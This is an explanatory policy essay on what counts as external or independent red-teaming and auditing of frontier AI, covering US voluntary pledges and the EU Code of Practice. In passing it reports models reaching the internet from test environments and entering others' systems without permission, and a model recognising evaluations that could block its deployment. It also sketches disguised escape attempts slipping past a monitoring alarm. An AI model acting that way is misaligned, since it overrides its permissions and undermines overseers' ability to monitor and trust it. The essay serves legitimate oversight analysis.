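# What Counts as External or Independent Red-Teaming in AI Policy

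## What red-teaming, external and independent mean

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. The practice began in military war games and spread to computer security, where a "red team" attacks an organisation's systems with permission and a "blue team" may defend them. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and in October 2023 an executive order by President Biden included red-teaming in a proposed system of federal oversight. People were slower to agree on what the word meant, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) still called it "fuzzy".

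As originally conceived, red-teaming could be done by insiders. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a red team as security experts, members of the organisation under attack, or both. Pledges, codes and laws on advanced AI increasingly call for testers who are "external", "third-party" or "independent", but they differ on who qualifies and on the terms under which testers work.

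### Attacking, measuring and auditing

Safeguards are measures developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Red-teaming is one kind of model evaluation, which covers any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

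Policy texts often treat three different activities as one: attacking safeguards, measuring capabilities and auditing compliance. An attack on safeguards tests whether a determined person can get past them, while a capability measurement tests what the model could do for someone who already has. A refusal is therefore a valid result in an attack, but in a capability measurement it hides what the model can do. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals. It also advises matching a safeguard test to the strength of the adversary, since a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts.

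An audit checks a company's practices or claims against stated criteria, and it may involve no attack. Suppose a company's safety policy promises to test before release whether each model will help with cyberattacks, have a senior manager sign the results, and keep the records for five years. An auditor reads the records, interviews the manager, and confirms that the company did all of this, so the company passes. But the test consisted of 200 blunt requests for malicious code, which the model refused, and nobody tried rephrasing any of them. A week after release, a user presents one of the same requests as a classroom exercise, splits it into harmless-looking steps, and gets working code. The audit was still correct, because the policy didn't specify how thorough the test had to be.

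In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to close that gap by making adversarial testing a core part of any audit that deals with misuse or security. Their model is penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own network and look for unexpected weaknesses instead of checking documented requirements. They therefore use "audit" to include red-teaming, while a law that uses the word may require only a review of documents.

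Some outside assessment involves no new test of the model either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own work, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply different methods. OpenAI chose the first kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method and results, not to mount their own attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company chose this approach because few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated the experiment, and reports that the reviewers' comments led to changes in the experiment.

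*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that anyone planning a red-teaming exercise state which system it targets, which safeguards are already in place, what threat it imitates and what would count as success. A company that promises to "red-team" without specifying any of these has committed to very little.

### Outside the company, and free of its control

An external tester is a person or organisation outside the developer, while an independent tester is free of the developer's control, which is harder to establish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluation in which testers can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and can communicate the findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. It adds two practical conditions, that testers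 can run and repeat the tests and that they have the means to continue over time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bases its own definition on financial, operational and management dependence.

Companies sometimes call their internal audit departments independent because those departments do not report to the product teams. Brundage and colleagues reject that usage. They point to Boeing, which by the time of the 737 MAX was certifying 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management. Developers' own staff know the model best and have the most access to it, but they work under the same kind of pressure. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury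 of Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Paid contractors work outside the company but depend on it for income. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline compensation and so avoid this financial dependence, but they still sign non-disclosure agreements and rely on the company for future invitations.

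Government testers are publicly funded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), includes nine countries and the European Union. Public funding doesn't give every member equal authority. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. Published accounts don't show Kenya running any models itself.

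Uninvited researchers tend to have the most freedom to speak, because they choose their own targets and don't have to show the developer a draft. But they also tend to have the least access, since they see only what a customer sees, usually after release. They also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

### What the tester can see

Many outsiders get access only when the product is public, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can leave too few samples for sound statistics.

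With **black-box access**, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary user can, though a developer can grant this access before release. It is enough to find jailbreaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because the results show how the system would behave. Failing to find a problem is weaker evidence than finding one. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

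A **helpful-only model** is a version of a model with few or no safeguards. It lets a tester measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave one to a panel of specialists, who tested it on biological scenarios they devised and scored how much its guidance would help.

**Visible reasoning**, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, helps a tester tell whether a model that fails a task is unable or unwilling to do it. Apollo Research, a non-profit that specialises in tests for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test in 52 per cent of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo would have missed those signs if it had seen only the answers,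 which were reassuring.

**Internal values** include logits and gradients. Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A tester can use them to calculate how likely that one-in-10,000 answer is without waiting for it to appear. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the model would alter the output, so an attacker can search systematically instead of guessing as a black-box tester must. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed.

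**Weights** are the learned numbers that make up the model. A tester with full access to them can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and study its internal workings directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made an early case for this access, and for access to code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Access to **internal systems and staff** gives a tester what testing a single model can't, including training logs, incident reports, unreleased models and the people who decide on releases. The tester can then find out whether the company follows its written policy, and whether it has a riskier internal model even though its public one seems safe.

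Labels for these steps vary. Charnock and colleagues count access to visible reasoning and to helpful-only models as forms of black-box access. Brundage and colleagues classify access to reasoning as "gray-box" and put helpful-only models under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". If a report says only that a tester had "gray-box access", readers can't be sure what that access included.

Developers have good reason to be cautious. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements can probably contain such risks. Some of the technical remedies are immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both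 sides' secrets, but so far only with small systems that were not in production.

### The terms of engagement

Six terms of engagement affect how much anyone can rely on an outside test: access, selection and payment, time, scope, publication, and conflicts of interest.

A developer that selects its own tester can pick a lenient one. Paying the tester the same fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but as Brundage and colleagues observe, the tester may still believe that future work, or access to the next model, depends on a favourable finding.

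Time limits mostly affect depth. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new methods or re-run tests that went wrong. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Computing budgets have a similar effect. When the UK institute raised the budget in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A real adversary may be an adaptive attacker, who studies the particular defence and changes method until something works or resources run out.

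Scope determines which system and which dangers the tester examines. Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions, so a clean result for the flagship chatbot does not apply to the others. It may not even apply to the chatbot itself once the company adds a tool or loosens a filter.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers that show how a developer can control publication. Testers must get written approval before they publish, and the contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published reports after review. But a reader who sees only approved reports cannot know what the review removed or whether other reports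 exist.

Conflicts of interest include shares in the developer, recent employment there and consulting work on the side. They are hard to avoid because the field is small, and many of the people qualified to examine the most advanced models hold equity in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, and let others take part if they disclose theirs. Auditors in other industries often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A specialist AI auditor could easily get a larger share than that from one client, because there are so few leading AI developers to work for.

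### How outsiders test models now

Brundage and colleagues provide the fullest survey of current practice, as of the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. A select few got early access to models, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case. Developers often left the methods out of their published accounts, and Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside testers without naming them. Testers also faced practical problems, such as very low query limits and developers updating the model mid-test, which invalidated earlier results.

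Participation was voluntary, and access to future models depended on staying on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues infer that testers may feel pressure to soften their conclusions, but they don't document a case. They include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which do this kind of testing, and they rely on their own experience where published evidence is lacking. Their paper is therefore well informed, but it is written by people with a stake in there being more audits. They seem too pessimistic when they say that evaluators rarely if ever see a model's reasoning. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used such access in its evaluations since GPT-5, though this exception covers only a handful of chosen testers.

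To show how much trust an audit deserves, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning, logits, some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
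| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of January 2026 as AAL-1, where auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI, at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, at $1 million or more. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 is the lowest level at which they require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

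## Voluntary promises: the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

American policy on outside testing of advanced AI began with promises that had no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In September 2026 six companies signed a shorter text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Both texts give outsiders a role, but the roles differ, and both let the companies set most of the terms of engagement.

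### The pledge of July 2023

In the first of the eight commitments, the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", to be done "in part" by independent experts, according to the White House's announcement-day fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the full commitment as internal and external red-teaming of "models or systems". The risks to cover included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, societal risks and national security more broadly.

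This wording gives companies a lot of discretion. The fact sheet calls the outside experts "independent" but doesn't define the word, and it sets no minimum for "in part". A company could run fifty exercises with its own staff, hire one biologist for an afternoon, and truthfully say that an outside expert had carried out part of the testing. "Models or systems" also lets the company choose whether to test the underlying model or the finished product with its filters on.

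The promise to test before release sets no minimum length for the testing, so a two-day test that ended the evening before a launch would count. The fact sheet also contains no commitment to delay a release, or to change anything, if the testers find a serious problem. The companies did not have to explain how they chose or paid their testers, what access they gave them, or what financial ties they had to them.

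In a separate commitment, the companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, including security and societal risks. But the companies write these reports themselves, and the commitment gave outside testers no right to publish their own.

The pledge also did not cover every model. The July text covered only generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models then on the market. Read literally, it let a company slightly behind the leaders release its best model ever without red-teaming it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. This closed the gap for companies behind the frontier, but still left out any smaller or cheaper model that a company released after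 its flagship, even one with weaker safeguards.

### Whether companies kept it

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to find out. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then settled the disagreements. The researchers attribute a good part of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, so the figure is some evidence of how vague the pledge was.

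The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Apple signed ten months after any other company, so it had less time to publish.

The red-teaming commitment was scored as three items: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of the risks named in the pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage, by documenting exercises in every risk area. Between four and 13 of the 16 companies must have shown that outsiders had red-teamed their systems, since external red-teaming was neither among the items that at least 14 companies satisfied nor among those that three or fewer did.

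These scores measure disclosure. A company that hired excellent testers but said nothing about it would get a zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. They still think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, and that seems right for a pledge whose stated purposes included earning the public's trust. A high score is also weak evidence of good testing, because on a yes-or-no item, a company that gave outsiders a few days with a finished product could earn the same point as one that gave them two months with a helpful-only model.

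It is also hard to tell whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish before they were scored, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge partly described what the leading laboratories already did.

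*MIT Technology Review* did a lighter check on the pledge's first anniversary, with broadly similar results. It asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Companies had also promised to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, which matters to researchers who test without an invitation. The average score on that commitment was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

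Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the White House's design, which had no mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has complied, and suggest that companies report publicly on what they did within about six months. Such a report could also show what a company would have done without the commitments.

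### A federal definition, and the Seoul commitments

Three months after the first pledge, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The order added that this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with developers of AI". Dedicated teams would usually do the work using adversarial methods, and the flaws they look for could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

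The definition describes what red-teamers do but not who they are, so a developer's own staff could satisfy it. The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines enabling developers to conduct red-teaming tests, so here too the developer is the tester. The definition presents collaboration with the developer as normal, which fits an invited contractor better than a hostile outsider. It reasonably describes common practice, but it does not help anyone decide whether a test was independent.

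The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the kind that most concerned the administration, was stricter. It covered models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent that. Officials therefore had to consider what a model was capable of, even if it refused such requests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place because they were the companies' own promises and were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

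By then the companies had made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories listed "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats among current best practices and affirmed that they would follow those practices. The more detailed clauses are weaker. Risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Each company should also explain "how, if at all," outside actors take part in assessing its models, a requirement it could meet by stating that none do.

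The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The promise of outside testing tends to be weaker still in these frameworks. Some companies promise to use external testers "as appropriate", others "when available and feasible". These conditions can be reasonable, since few people can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a company shouldn't have to hire an unqualified tester just to keep its word. But the company alone decides when the condition applies. Suppose a developer plans to launch in ten days and the only team it trusts is busy for the next three weeks. It can launch without outside testing and still keep its promise, because no tester was "available". If it had planned the launch a month later, the same promise would have required the test. Outsiders can't tell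 a fair exception from an excuse unless the company has to publish its reasons each time.

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out on 29 September 2026. It concerns AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had joined the 2023 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon had also joined that pledge but did not sign the accord.

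The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out one by one:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
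- **An internal team** checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both the internal and the external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

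Recent incidents prompted the clause on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. These happened during testing, so a promise to red-team products before release would have done little to catch them.

The wording about the auditor is important for outside testing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard of the Associated Press quote the phrase "independent external auditor" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mascellino's account of the clause also includes "or evaluator", which matters because an auditor may only check records, while an evaluator may run tests. The "or" lets a company choose either. None of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them,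 requires anyone to attack a model.

To illustrate the difference with one of these controls, suppose a company has software meant to raise an alarm whenever a model under test tries to reach an outside network. An auditor reads the log, finds twelve alarms in six months, confirms that an engineer investigated each one within a day, and reports that the control works. An evaluator instead stages twenty escape attempts, some disguised as routine software updates, and finds that six raised no alarm. Both have assessed whether the control was working, but the board would learn only from the evaluator's report that it missed some attempts.

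These commitments had no dates at first. On 3 December 2026 the signatories met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The pledges remain voluntary, but by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

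The White House's wording is looser than the Accord's. In the statement that Reuters quoted, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The statement applies "independent" to the board committee but not to the auditor, and it omits the evaluator. A press statement is a summary, and nobody has said that the change was deliberate, but a company in a hurry could reasonably take it to mean that an ordinary audit firm is enough.

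### Putting the six questions to the Accord

The table compares what the two White House texts settle for the outside tester.

| Term of engagement | Pledge of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | No rule | The company hires the auditor; no rule on how it chooses or pays |
| Access | No rule | No rule |
| Time | Before release; no minimum length | A date for hiring; no minimum length and no date for finishing |
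| Scope | Listed risk areas, for the most powerful new models | Whether the company's own controls work |
| Publication | The company reports to the public | The auditor reports to a board committee |
| Conflicts of interest | "Independent experts", undefined | "Independent external auditor", undefined |

On paper, the Accord's biggest advance is that findings go to directors who are separate from management and are supposed to make sure that problems get fixed. In 2023, an outside expert might have reported to the same managers who wanted to launch the product. The change helps anyone inside the company who wants to raise an alarm, but it doesn't help people outside, because the commitments don't provide for a public version of the auditor's report, or even a summary of what the auditor examined.

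The scope of the audit is a problem because the auditor will assess controls that the company designs. The minimum standards due in January are also, in the White House's words, "internal standards". If those standards are low, an honest auditor can still find that the company meets them. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices. Peers may push a lax company to raise its standards, but the group may also settle on whatever all six already do.

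The order of the dates makes this worse, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. A careful auditor would want to see the standards before agreeing to the job, and some companies will be tempted to ask the firm they have just hired to help write them, which would leave that firm checking its own work. Four weeks is also very little time to find a new auditor, negotiate access and check for conflicts, so many companies seem likely to turn to firms they already pay for something else, such as financial or security audits.

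The Accord doesn't specify what the auditor can see. An audit would satisfy the text whether it included interviews with engineers and tests on internal models or only a review of written policies. The government's own testing doesn't resolve this. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 dealt with that testing through a separate voluntary framework, which was still secret on 9 September, when a group of advocates asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

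### The auditors' complaint

Some critics of these gaps would like to do the auditing themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She warns that a firm could assess controls it helped to design, or that an assessment could be too narrow to cover the major risks but still look to customers like approval of the whole system.

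Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, published methods, independent review of the assessors' own quality, and reports that clearly state their omissions. She would add accreditation where it suits the work. She also thinks an assessor must be able to stand by an unwelcome finding when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. Under the Accord, the assessor can report to a board committee in that case but has no protection against losing the contract.

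Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as she and *Fortune* both state. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with worse work. He is open about the second benefit being commercial. Rules on who qualifies would raise demand for established firms and could shut out new or cheaper ones.

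This interest is a good reason to be careful with the remedy, accreditation, but not much reason to doubt the diagnosis, since anyone can check whether a one-page text defines independence. A firm may have an excellent record of examining access controls and data-protection policies and still have nobody who can break a model's safeguards. Desai concedes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and AIUC that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Qualification rules that followed the accountants' model alone could exclude the small research groups that now do most of the demanding technical testing.

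Other critics object to the voluntary approach as a whole. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Their objection would apply even if the pledges defined "independent" perfectly, because a company could still abandon its commitments.

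### Why start with one page

The Accord's defenders do not claim that it is complete. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said its value was that the whole industry could agree to it. Amodei, who has called for AI development to slow down, also called it "a start" and added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The text leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

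A serious argument for voluntary pledges is that outside auditing of AI is young, and nobody yet knows which methods work. A law that fixed the method now might bind companies to a poor one for years, and lawyers would shape the audits to limit liability rather than to find problems. Wang and colleagues are not enthusiastic about voluntary measures, but they grant that such measures let companies pilot different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing legal risk. A short text is also quicker to agree on. Six competitors signed the Accord, including some whose leaders disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is. If each company then tries a different kind of auditor, legislators could draw on the results when writing a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, similarly defended the Accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate,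 including in safety.

How convincing this is depends on whether outsiders will see the results of the experiment. If the contracts, methods and findings all stay confidential, legislators will learn only that six companies hired six auditors. The 2023 pledge was also meant to hold until regulation arrived, and the Biden administration said it would pursue legislation. Three years later, five of the pledge's signatories signed another voluntary text, and the best study of the 2023 pledge had to rely on what the companies chose to post on their websites.

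The Accord's signatories and promoters also disagree about what should follow it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's "a start" with the reaction of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, who treated the job as done and credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". Trump called the text "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the launch the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The case for the Accord as a modest first step is much weaker if the government that arranged it doesn't intend to go further. Some American statutes and bills on audits do go further, but they did not result from the Accord.

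### From testing products to checking companies

Under the 2023 pledge, outside experts were to look for dangerous behaviour in a model before its release. Under the 2026 pledge, an outside auditor checks whether the company's controls work during training and deployment, including for models that the public may never use. This change is a sensible response to incidents in which models caused trouble before release, but a company can keep the newer pledge without any outsider trying to make a model misbehave.

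The Accord covers a narrower range of risks than the 2023 pledges. The 2023 signatories promised to look at effects on society, including bias, alongside biological and cyber threats. The Accord lists alignment, cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.

Follow-up has improved. In 2023 the White House set no dates and appointed nobody to check. In 2026 deadlines followed the signatures by about nine weeks, and a task force meets the companies and publishes what they agreed. By February 2027 it should at least be possible to ask each of the six companies whom it hired as auditor, but the Accord doesn't oblige any of them to answer in public or to reveal what the auditor found.

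## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Such models are at the frontier of capability and could cause large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply, a power nobody has under the White House pledges.

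Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who has to do the testing. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company could therefore satisfy the Act's wording with its own red team. The call for outside testers comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help companies show that they comply with the Act.

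Companies may rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. A company that doesn't want outside testers could decline to sign and argue that its internal testing is good enough, but it would risk the Commission disagreeing.

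The Code came out on 10 July 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains the rules on outside testing and applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

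### The definition, phrase by phrase

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines "independent external" in one sentence of the chapter's glossary. The definition begins with "a natural or legal person", so a lone consultant can qualify, as can a company or an institute.

This person must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Management dependence is the easiest to recognise. It exists, for instance, if the developer appoints the tester's directors. A tester that can't work without the developer's staff or offices is operationally dependent. Financial dependence is harder to pin down. The Code allows none, but dependence is a matter of degree, and the Code gives no maximum share of income from the developer, no list of forbidden interests and no period for which past contracts count.

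The definition also rules out dependence on the developer's "subsidiaries or associates", which stops a company from paying its tester through a subsidiary. It doesn't mention parent companies or large shareholders. A tester that depended on grants from the developer's biggest investor would meet the definition unless the investor counts as an "associate", which the glossary doesn't define.

The tester must be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions" or making recommendations. This protects the tester's conclusions but doesn't guarantee the tester a say in what to test. If a developer asks only whether its model can write phishing emails, the tester can answer freely and never find out whether the model can break into a power company's network. The phrase doesn't cover publication either, so a contract could satisfy it while forbidding the tester to tell anyone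 that a model is dangerous.

The sentence ends with "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". "Including" normally introduces examples, but the glossary uses it to introduce the minimum that a term requires. Both items are therefore compulsory, and even an honest evaluator does not meet the definition without a conflict-of-interest policy. Whoever writes the policy decides what it contains.

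### Three invented testers

Suppose a security firm earns €3.5 million of its €5 million income from one developer. Losing that client would force it to lay off most of its staff, so on any sensible reading it is financially dependent and cannot be that developer's independent evaluator. But the definition concerns only the developer whose model is being tested, so the same firm could test a competitor's model and count as independent, even though it has an obvious incentive to find fault to please its main client.

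A non-profit might receive €2 million a year in foundation grants and another €200,000 in free model credits from the developer. The credits it uses for the test itself can't disqualify it as independent, because another part of the Code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access. Credits for its other research are harder to judge. If it would have to drop half its projects without them, it depends on the developer in practice, whatever its accounts show. But with €2 million in grants it could probably buy the credits itself, so it should count as independent.

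A government institute with a public budget does not depend on the developer for funding or management. It may need the developer's goodwill to get access to an unreleased model, but so does almost every outside tester, and counting that as operational dependence would disqualify nearly all of them. A more likely problem is a staff member who owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there, which the institute's conflict-of-interest policy should catch. The definition covers only dependence on the company, so it does not address a government's interest in seeing its national champion succeed.

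Ordinary payment probably doesn't count as "financial dependence". Under the Code, developers appoint the evaluators and must give them adequate resources, including computing budgets, and it would be odd if accepting those resources ended an evaluator's independence. A more workable test is whether the evaluator could lose the client and carry on much as before. A university group that gets 5 per cent of its income from the developer would pass this test, but the security firm would not. In the cases between, including the 10 to 15 per cent at which auditors in other industries start to worry, the developer makes the first judgement about whether the evaluator is independent.

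The developer doesn't have to explain that judgement very fully. It must tell the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why it chose an evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria are expertise, information security and a promise of confidentiality. Independence isn't one of them, so a developer could describe its evaluator's competence at length without disclosing how much it pays the evaluator.

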